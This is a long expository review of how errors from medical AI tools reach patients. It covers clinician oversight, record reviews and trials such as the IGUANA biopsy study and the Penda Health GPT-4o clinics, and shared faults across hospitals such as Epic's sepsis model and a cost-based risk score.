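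The experiments do not justify abandoning clinician review, because some readers resisted wrong outputs. False flags had no significant effect on the most experienced readers' ratings in the aneurysm experiment, and even inexperienced readers of mammograms rated about a fifth of them correctly despite a wrong suggestion. But the experiments also show that a clinician's presence is not enough. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* (van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, 2026) sets out four conditions for human judgement to work as a safeguard: the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time and attention to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical chance to intervene.

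The aneurysm readers who assumed that the tool rarely missed anything did not know enough about it. Its published sensitivity would have helped them, though a list of the kinds of case it tends to miss would probably have helped more. General training does not replace this information, as the results of the 44 physicians who took a 20-hour course show.

How carefully clinicians check the software's output depends mainly on staffing. A radiologist with forty films waiting may know where the software tends to fail but have no time to check for those errors.

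Clinicians may feel unable to overrule an AI even when the rules allow it. Two of the aneurysm readers said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a flag they doubted. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when a report mentions an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, but also for ignoring advice that was correct. Ordering a needless scan is therefore safer for the doctor, though not necessarily for the patient.

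*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* uses "oversight asymmetry" to describe a situation in which someone is responsible for checking but lacks the knowledge, time or power to do it. A doctor who signs AI-drafted notes at the end of a long clinic is in this position if much of the relevant information came from a nurse or relative the doctor never spoke to.

The four conditions come from argument and from studies of their separate parts. A trial that gave one group of clinicians all four and planted the same errors for everyone would show how much the conditions raise the share of errors caught. Even with all four in place, clinicians would have no chance to catch some errors in time, such as when triage software delays an urgent X-ray before any radiologist has seen it.

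## Record reviews and trials: following errors through to patients

Researchers can collect an AI tool's errors and follow each one through the patient's records to see what happened to the patient after a clinician accepted or rejected it. A randomised trial instead compares how groups of patients fare with and without the tool, and usually doesn't trace individual errors.

### Missed abnormalities in colon biopsies

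*Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the errors of IGUANA, a program that examines biopsies from the colon and rectum. During a colonoscopy, a doctor takes small tissue samples, often from several places. A laboratory mounts them on slides and scans them, and IGUANA classifies each slide as normal or abnormal. The plan is for it to report normal slides automatically, so that overstretched pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue) don't have to look at them. A false negative would therefore go straight into the patient's record without a pathologist checking it, whereas in the chest X-ray example a radiologist might catch the miss.

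Pathologists at a hospital trust in Coventry had already diagnosed 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients, and the researchers compared IGUANA's answers with theirs, so the software played no part in these patients' care. IGUANA classified 220 abnormal slides, from 164 patients, as normal, which is 4.4% of all slides and 10.4% of the abnormal ones. It also flagged 116 normal slides as abnormal. By these figures, about 1 in 14 of the slides that IGUANA called normal would have gone out with a wrong report.

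Two pathologists re-examined the missed slides. A clinical team then read each patient's history, colonoscopy findings and notes, and judged how a "normal" report would have affected the patient. They graded the harm on a five-level scale that the Royal College of Pathologists published for reviewing pathologists' own errors. Minimal harm includes a delay of less than three months, minor harm includes a longer delay, and major harm includes losing an organ or dying.

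For 129 of the patients, IGUANA had examined every colon sample from that colonoscopy, so the team could judge the whole case. They also judged each slide as if it were the patient's only one.

| Harm from a "normal" report | Patients, whole case judged | Slides from those patients | All slides, each judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 (88.4%) | 150 | 94 (42.9%) |
| Minimal | 10 (7.8%) | 18 | 90 (41.1%) |
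| Minor | 3 (2.3%) | 6 | 32 (14.6%) |
| Moderate | 1 (0.8%) | 2 | 2 (0.9%) |
| Major | 1 (0.8%) | 1 | 1 (0.5%) |

Judged alone, 57.1% of the slides would have led to some harm. That share fell to 15% once the team considered everything else in the case, and 11.6% of the patients would have come to harm.

Nearly all of that fall is in the two mildest categories. Each column has two slides with moderate harm and one with major harm, and these are probably the same three slides. Three slides from two patients are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to treat 88.4% as the chance that a serious miss would be harmless.

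### What protected the patients

The most common protection, recorded 40 times, was that IGUANA had flagged another biopsy from the same patient that showed the disease. In 39 instances, the missed abnormality was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed and that needed nothing further. In 18, it was too minor to change the patient's care. In most of the others, the patient was already on the right treatment, or doctors had started it because of what they saw during the colonoscopy.

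Each of these protections can fail. Another biopsy helps only if the doctor took one and the software reads it correctly. Sometimes IGUANA had detected a small abnormal area but called the slide normal because the rest of it was. In those cases, a second sample might well show more of the disease. But IGUANA had never been trained to recognise granulomas, small clusters of immune cells found in some bowel diseases, so it could miss them on every slide from the same patient. The biopsies would then not be independent checks.

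In microscopic colitis, the bowel typically looks normal during a colonoscopy because the inflammation is visible only under a microscope, so the biopsy may be the only evidence of the disease. Of the 15 patients who would have come to harm, 5 had this condition.

How much the removed polyps protect a patient from the effects of a missed one depends partly on local follow-up rules. The team counted a missed adenoma as harmless if British guidelines would have set the same follow-up had it been found. In a country that brings such patients back sooner, the same miss would count as a delay.

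The effect of an error is harder to judge for patients who were already on the right treatment. Their doctors actually received a correct report that confirmed the disease. If they had received a "normal" report instead, some might have stopped the treatment. The review assumes that they would have continued it, but the records cannot show whether that is true.

The most serious missed diagnosis was an unusual bowel cancer, made up mostly of signet ring cells, on a single slide. It was presumably the one case of major harm. One case in 2,080 patients is a rate of about 5 in 10,000, but with only a single case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 to about 27 in 10,000.

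There are other reasons for caution. The 88.4% leaves out 35 of the 164 patients with a missed slide, because IGUANA had not examined all their samples or, in one case, the hospital had no information about the patient. The number harmed would be 15 of the 2,080 patients (0.7%) if none of the 35 came to harm, and 50 (2.4%) if all of them did. The pathologists knew the original diagnosis when they re-examined the slides. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Histofy, a company in Coventry, so an independent team should repeat the review.

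Evans and colleagues conclude that IGUANA may be more suitable for use than one would expect from its error rate. That is a fair conclusion for the average patient. A hospital would also need to know how many of the same slides its pathologists would miss in a normal working week, which the study did not measure. Unlike the software, a pathologist who is unsure about a slide can order deeper cuts of the tissue or ask a colleague.

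Few developers carry out this kind of review. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* (2026) describes a planned review of an algorithm that guides the use of blood cultures (tests for microbes in the blood). The result will be the basis for deciding whether to use the algorithm at all. The protocol points out that existing guidelines for evaluating medical AI were not designed to assess how errors affect patients.

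### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan review that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite used records of what clinicians did after receiving wrong advice, whereas reviewers in the colon study had to imagine how doctors would have responded to a wrong output. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. From July to September 2024, they could press a button in the electronic record to get advice from the language model GPT-4o, based on what they had written so far. They requested advice in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations.

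Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters, comparing the clinician's first notes, the advice and the final notes. They judged the advice harmful in 115 encounters (7.8%), with a minor safety concern in 78 and a major one in 37. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 encounters and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the other 48 (42%), which is the closest figure here to a catch rate from everyday practice.

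Penda's clinical quality team then searched follow-up records and incident reports for all the patients with harmful advice, and found no resulting adverse outcome. This is reassuring, but the search could find only recorded outcomes, and might have missed a patient who got worse and went to another hospital. The number of patients is also small, so even with perfect follow-up, finding no injuries among 67 patients is compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 4%. If clinicians adopted harmful advice at the same rate in all 36,670 consultations, there would be about 1,700 such patients, and a 4% injury rate would mean about 70 people injured.

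However, the sample may not represent all those consultations, because it includes only encounters in which the clinician asked for the longest type of advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians chose that type in only 15% of their interactions with the tool between February and September 2024, and usually preferred a short summary. They also used the tool mainly for difficult or unclear cases, in which harmful advice may be more likely.

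### Risks removed and risks added

Clinicians make mistakes without AI too. In 547 encounters (37%), the reviewers found a safety concern in the notes the clinician wrote before seeing any advice. The tool helped in some of these encounters. One child came with a cough and abdominal pain, and the clinician's first notes contained no bowel-related diagnosis. After reading in the tool's advice that the child had been soiling for a long time and might be constipated, the clinician examined the child again, added a diagnosis and started treatment.

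The paper counts such successes inconsistently. According to the abstract, the tool "fully mitigated" a risk in 118 encounters, but the results section gives 67 in which it removed the risk fully and 51 in which it did so partly. Counting both full and partial effects, the tool reduced a risk in 118 encounters and clinicians adopted harmful advice into the final notes in 67, which matches the earlier 67 only by coincidence. Counting only full effects, the numbers are 67 and 25. Both comparisons favour the tool, but neither takes account of how serious each risk was.

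The success rate also depends on the denominator. The 118 successes are 22% of the 547 encounters with a safety concern in the first notes. The rate is 25% if the denominator is instead the 118 successes plus the 362 encounters in which the tool gave helpful advice about a risk but the clinician did not follow it. By either measure, clinicians seem to have followed useful warnings much less often than harmful advice, of which they adopted 58%.

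There may be a simpler explanation for this than poor judgement. When Agweyu and colleagues checked the advice with major safety concerns, they found that many of the ratings were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, as when the AI endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Going along with such advice takes no effort, while following a warning means changing the plan, perhaps after the clinician has already explained it to the patient. The AI would then have failed to catch the clinician's error, but would not have introduced a new one. The published counts do not show how many of the 67 cases were of this kind.

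Reviewers can also differ greatly over what counts as harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal audit in which Penda's quality team scored 99 outputs from the same version of the tool and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful by the audit's standards, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must therefore have used different standards or seen different kinds of output.

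Users' ratings would have revealed little of the problem. Clinicians gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to 31% of the tool's responses, and Obong'o and colleagues report that 99.5% of these ratings were positive. A hospital that relied on ratings to find harmful advice would probably miss most of it, because clinicians have no reason to complain about an error they don't recognise, and if they do recognise it they can disregard the advice without rating it.

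### The trial at the same clinics

Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background and check the notes as the clinician wrote them. It shows green for no concern and yellow for moderate concern, while red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

Korom and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without this version across 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

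A randomised trial followed from April to July 2025, still with GPT-4o. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Each clinician stayed in one group, because a clinician who switched back and forth would carry over what they had learned from the tool. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who telephoned them 3 and 14 days later knew which group the clinician was in.

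The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. A panel of family physicians decided which cases qualified. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347.

| Outcome within 14 days | With AI (4,693 patients) | Without AI (4,654 patients) |
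|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admission to hospital or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

In the raw percentages, treatment failure was slightly more common with AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the clinics contributed patients unevenly to the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where the AI group was larger, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Neither figure shows a clear effect. The estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to 1 more.

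The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which adds some uncertainty. These numbers are small for a trial of this size, but there were only 196 treatment failures altogether, so a few dozen unknown outcomes could matter.

Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital during the study, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. The panel also examined 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert. They rated 918 as safe or mostly safe, 40 as neutral and 42 (4.2%) as at least somewhat unsafe. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the panel thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716. At least 634 of those decisions concerned advice rated safe or mostly safe, so the usual mistake was presumably to disregard at least part of some good advice.

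A wrong green signal is a different danger because it indicates that nothing is wrong when a clinician has made a serious mistake. It is like a "clear" mark on an X-ray that shows a tumour. A review of red alerts cannot find wrong green signals.

### Why a null result does not mean that no error did harm

A trial measures a tool's net effect. If the AI's advice prevented 20 treatment failures and caused 10 others, the trial would record 10 fewer failures in the AI group, and the total would not show that the AI had harmed 10 patients. If the advice prevented 10 and caused 10, the trial would show no effect.

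To find those patients, someone would have to read the advice given in each case of treatment failure. The panel decided which cases were failures without seeing the AI's outputs. This helped keep the comparison between the groups fair, but it meant the main result could not link a failure to a particular piece of advice. A further review of the 102 failures in the AI group could make that link, and Agweyu and colleagues plan to deposit advice and outcomes in a public archive.

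*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main international guideline on reporting randomised trials, warns that trials cannot detect differences in uncommon or rare harms. The Kenyan trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but detecting modest differences in admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Even if the reviewers were right that the AI caused no serious event among 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, Penda's clinics, which see over 1,000 patients a day, would have a serious event caused by the AI every day or two.

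Fourteen days is also too short to reveal many diagnostic errors. In the case HSSIB investigated, Tracey's lung cancer went undetected for nine months. If a clinical officer in this trial had accepted wrong reassurance about such a patient, the case would probably have counted as a success unless the cough brought the patient back within two weeks. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, for whom wrong advice could do the most harm.

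The result makes a large increase in treatment failure unlikely for the average patient. The record review alone could not show this because it had no comparison group.

### Cascades of care

A false positive can do harm even if everyone responds to it properly. It gives a doctor a reason to order a test, and if the result is unclear or unexpected, that leads to another test or treatment. Doctors call this a cascade of care. Every step after the false positive may be good practice, unlike in the error cascades described earlier, where one mistake leads to another.

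The length of the cascade depends largely on what it takes to rule out the finding. If IGUANA wrongly flags a normal biopsy, a pathologist looks at the slide and should report it as normal. The patient has no extra procedure and may never know about the error. Evans and colleagues treated the 116 false positives as harmless for this reason and did not examine them in detail. They were probably right about most of them, though experiments on automation bias suggest that a few pathologists might see disease because the software's flag led them to expect it.

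If chest X-ray software wrongly flags a nodule, the patient needs another test. A correct flag can also start a cascade. In the study of 512 outpatients who had a CT after software flagged a nodule, roughly 330 had a real nodule but no cancer diagnosis, assuming all the cancers were among the confirmed nodules.

The software detected real nodules in these patients, so they do not count as false positives. But their cascade could be the longest, because doctors often cannot be sure that a small nodule on a CT is harmless and may order repeat scans over months or years. Counting only false positives would therefore miss much of the extra care. However, some of these nodules would have been found without the software, and the study had no comparison group to show how many.

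A randomised trial can provide that comparison. In the colonoscopy trial by Repici and colleagues, doctors using AI found adenomas in about 14 more patients in every 100 than without it. Doctors normally remove adenomas when they find them, so some of these patients will have avoided a later cancer, while others will have had a growth removed that would never have caused them problems. Local guidelines determine whether a small adenoma also means an earlier repeat colonoscopy.

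The Kenyan trial measured spending on antibiotics, one kind of care that AI advice can trigger. Spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), though this analysis was added after the trial. A lower average does not rule out cascades in individual patients. In the earlier record review, a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an unsuitable antibiotic.

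To measure a whole cascade, a trial would have to count every later test, procedure, complication and hospital visit in both groups, for long enough to include the repeat scans. A trial that stops at the first confirmatory test records the benefit of finding disease early but misses most of the harm to people who turn out to be healthy.

### How trials report AI errors

Trials could show how often wrong outputs lead to wrong treatment if researchers recorded both. In 2024, Kale and colleagues set out to collect this evidence from all randomised trials of AI medical devices. They planned to compare how often the AI was wrong with how often clinicians then made the wrong decision, such as giving a patient a drug the AI had wrongly suggested. They screened 11,913 papers, selected 423 to read in full, and expected to be drafting the results by July 2024.

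The results of the review planned by Kale and colleagues do not seem to have appeared by October 2026. A finished review would normally cite its own protocol, but the journal's page for the protocol listed no citations in May 2026. The protocol gives only an early impression that trials report harm inconsistently and often do not mention adverse events at all.

Other reviews have checked trials against CONSORT-AI, a checklist published in 2020 for reporting trials of AI. One item asks researchers to describe any analysis of the AI's errors and how they identified them, or to explain why they did no such analysis. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found that only 27 of 74 reports (36.5%) fully met this item. A report could meet it by explaining why researchers did no analysis, so even fewer trials may have examined errors.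 None of the reports fully described how researchers handled poor or missing input, a common source of wrong outputs.

Trials of older kinds of AI were no better. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported on a review in which 38 of 41 trials fell short on the items about poor input and error analysis. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025) found the same gap in both trial protocols and published results. Researchers write protocols before a trial begins, so this suggests that many never planned to analyse errors, and that limited journal space doesn't fully explain the gap.

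Researchers have paid even less attention to the step between a wrong output and a wrong decision. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026) reviewed 11 studies of tools in clinical use. Two had planned in advance to monitor adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overruled it. The Kenyan studies are unusual in reporting these rates.

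If a trial report mentions no harm from AI errors, there may have been no errors, clinicians may have caught them, or nobody may have looked. This ambiguity helps to explain why Sebin and Karaman Sebin found no single estimate in the literature of the rate of patient harm per use of AI. Most products have no trial to report. According to HealthDay (2026), a study by Abulibdeh and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only 3 of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

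The missing details also make it harder to trace a fault discovered later. Ko and colleagues found that only 17 of the 74 reports gave full information about the version of the AI used. If a version later proves faulty, readers of many of the other reports may be unable to tell whether those trials used it on their patients.

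## Studies across institutions: one faulty model in many hospitals

A trial or record review normally follows one tool in one group of clinics. When hundreds of hospitals run the same model, a fault found at one may be present at all of them. The earlier example of fifty hospitals with the same X-ray software used an invented fault. Several real faults are well documented, although researchers know much more about the models' errors than about any injuries that followed.

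### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, so they depended largely on Epic's own account of how well it worked.

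*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

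At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), and the patient had sepsis in only 12% of those. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model also missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%).

*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) points out that 1,030 of those 1,709 patients still received antibiotics on time, and that later accounts often misread another figure, the 183 patients flagged by the model who had not received timely antibiotics. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

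| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,030 | 679 | 1,709 |
| Total | 1,690 | 862 | 2,552 |

The model flagged 39% of the patients whom doctors treated promptly, but only 21% of those whom they did not treat promptly. It was therefore least useful for the patients who most needed a second check. Most of the 679 patients in the lower right-hand cell would presumably have been treated late even without the model, so 679 is not a count of people it harmed.

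How Epic built the model helps explain the pattern. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified past sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that reached a similar conclusion.

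Epic disputed the 2021 findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. He did not accuse the company of a miscalculation.

Every hospital with the model had the same weakness, but their error rates differed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several validations. Multiplying Michigan's figure by the number of hospitals therefore would not reliably estimate the number of missed cases nationwide.

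### A shock to 24 hospitals at once

COVID-19 showed how an outside event can affect one model in many places. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) then looked for the same surge at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

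The share of patients for whom the model raised alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first local COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, partly because they had cancelled planned operations. The increase was more consistent at large hospitals than at small ones.

The researchers did not check whether the alerts were correct. The remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been justified. However, the usual response to a sepsis alert assumes a bacterial infection, and COVID-19 is viral. Staff had to deal with the alerts either way, when they had little time to spare. An insurer who treated the 24 hospitals as independent risks would have underestimated the chance of all of them having a bad month at the same time. But the study counted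 alerts, not errors or losses, so it does not provide the correlation for the earlier insurance formula.

### Epic's second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, according to a company statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of organ failure along with a suspected infection. Epic said in the same statement, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own patients' records.

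Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
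| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version of the model did better than the first at all four sites. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

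A fault could still spread between hospitals through a copied threshold, even if the software worked as designed. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, perhaps far fewer.

During a patient's first hour, the model is unreliable without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available (last row of the table). At Michigan, this removed almost a third of the sepsis cases. Hospitals that process blood tests slowly will have more patients without a usable warning, and the AUC does not reflect this.

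Even the number of missed cases depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model as a silent trial, hiding its scores from clinicians, during 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Across three established definitions, the number of encounters involving sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

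They also repeated the Sepsis-3 analysis using only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In a broadly similar check in the four-site study, it fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so it is unclear how much the new version still depends on doctors' suspicions.

According to Epic's figures, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

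### A score that predicted cost instead of need

A model can also work as designed and fail patients because its designers chose the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra support, such as help from a dedicated nurse. The score predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need.

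The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care. The score therefore rated Black patients as needing less help than equally ill White patients. At the cutoff for automatically qualifying for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

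The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the fault, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found it because they could compare the scores with patients' actual health in one hospital's records. Sebin and Karaman Sebin use the case to argue that a hospital should check what a model predicts, and whether that target is justified, before checking its accuracy.

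Health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates. This figure counts everyone assessed by several companies' products, not only the people who were disadvantaged. It still shows how one design choice can affect patients wherever developers make it, even if their products share no code.

### False alarms at the Veterans Health Administration

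The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) runs a model called Care Assessment Needs (CAN), which estimates each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. It scores more than five million veterans every week. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) reconstructed its scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked what had happened to the patients by the following March.

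Of the veterans in the top tenth of scores, 18.3% were hospitalized or died in the first of these periods and 14.3% in the last. The share of low-risk veterans whom the model wrongly flagged rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. In a population this large, that rise meant 18,288 extra false positives, about 4% more than at the old rate.

Most of this change probably came from a fall in hospital admissions and deaths, rather than from the model becoming worse at ranking patients. CAN scores are ranks, so a tenth of veterans always fall in the top tenth, however many become ill. Over the study period, the share of all veterans who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The top tenth included about 48% of these cases in both the first year and the last. If that share had stayed exactly the same, the 18.3% would still have fallen to about 14.4%.

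Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how often veterans visited clinics and had tests. They found no significant drift before the pandemic. But the largest yearly drop, from about 18.4% to 15.7%, was in the scores from December 2019. The 90 days that followed ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only just reached most American hospitals, so something else may also have contributed.

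The false positives also affected the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, a measure VA managers use to judge services. It stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, so a manager would have seen little change. Yet among those who had a visit, the share who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%, so the measure no longer described quite the same group of patients. The visits to false positives may still have been useful, since palliative care can help people who stay out of hospital for the next 90 days.

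### The QRISK2 calculator

Shared-cause failures also happen in software without AI. QRISK2 is a published formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and GPs in England used it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. In May 2016, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced that it was investigating the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, a record system that about a third of English practices used. The formula was sound, but the software misapplied it, overestimating some patients' risk and underestimating others'. The problem may have dated back to 2009.

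In its statement, the MHRA described the risk to patients as low and the number affected as limited, and said that GPs would contact anyone who needed further action. Newspapers reported that as many as 300,000 patients might be affected. Neither the statement nor that estimate shows how many patients GPs reviewed, or how many of those patients then started or stopped a drug.

The software company could correct the calculator for every practice at once, but doctors still had to reconsider past decisions one patient at a time. Doctors could hardly have noticed the error themselves, because a risk of 8% looks as plausible as the correct 12%.

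### How long the faults lasted

The real cases give some idea of the time before discovery, the input that mattered most in the worked example with fifty hospitals.

| Fault | Began | Came to light | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic model misses most sepsis | 2018 | June 2021 | Researchers at one hospital system |
| Epic alerts surge in the pandemic | Spring 2020 | Within about four weeks | Nurses |
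| Score uses cost as a stand-in for need | 2015 or earlier | October 2019 | Researchers with one hospital's records |
| More of the VA model's flags are false | Early 2020 | August 2025 | Researchers with national VA records |
| Calculator gives wrong heart risks | Possibly 2009 | May 2016 | The MHRA announced it; the original source is unclear |

The dates in the third column are mostly publication dates, and some of the people involved will have known about the faults earlier. Even so, four of the five faults lasted for years, and the exception disrupted nurses' work. A missed case of sepsis or a wrong risk score causes no such disruption, so someone has to look for it.

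At the worked example's rate of 360 patients a month, a fault would reach nearly 13,000 patients in three years and about 30,000 in seven. Faults may last longer on average than the table suggests, because it can include only those that somebody found.

### Different models that fail the same patients

Buying from different companies seems an obvious way to avoid a shared-cause failure, but it works only if the products make different mistakes. Outcome homogenisation is the tendency of the same people to get bad outcomes from every system that assesses them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it as a ratio:

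H = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

Suppose two hospitals use different X-ray software, and each program misses 10% of tumours. If the misses were independent, 1% of tumours would get past both programs. If 4% do, H is 4 (4% divided by 1%), and a patient who goes to the second hospital for another opinion has much less protection than if the misses were independent.

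The same ratio, H, can be calculated for a model and the staff who work beside it. In the 2021 sepsis data, the model missed 67% of cases and doctors gave no timely antibiotics in 34%. Both failures occurred in 679 patients, compared with about 577 expected if they had been independent. H was therefore about 1.2, which means the model and the doctors were only mildly dependent checks.

Different products can share a weakness because their developers trained them on the same data. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* describes an experiment by Zech and colleagues (2018) in which a model was trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH Clinical Center. Pneumonia was present on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. A model could therefore do well just by identifying a film's source from markers, scanner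 characteristics and file processing. Ranking films by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia model scored 0.931 on new films from the same two systems but only 0.815 on films from a third.

When Zech and colleagues equalized pneumonia rates between hospitals, the model performed more consistently across them. When they made the rates differ tenfold, it improved on films from the hospitals it was trained on and got worse on films from the one it hadn't seen. This was a research model, so no patients were at risk. But any company that trained on the same collection of films could easily have built a product with the same flaw, and testing it on films from that collection would have made it look better.

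Shared labels have a similar effect. The four-site sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would count as healthy. Like the tumours archived as "clear" in the earlier X-ray example, such cases can mislead every model that learns from the labels, whichever company makes it.

Sometimes the fault comes from a measuring device. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. Two models from unrelated companies may both receive the same falsely normal reading.

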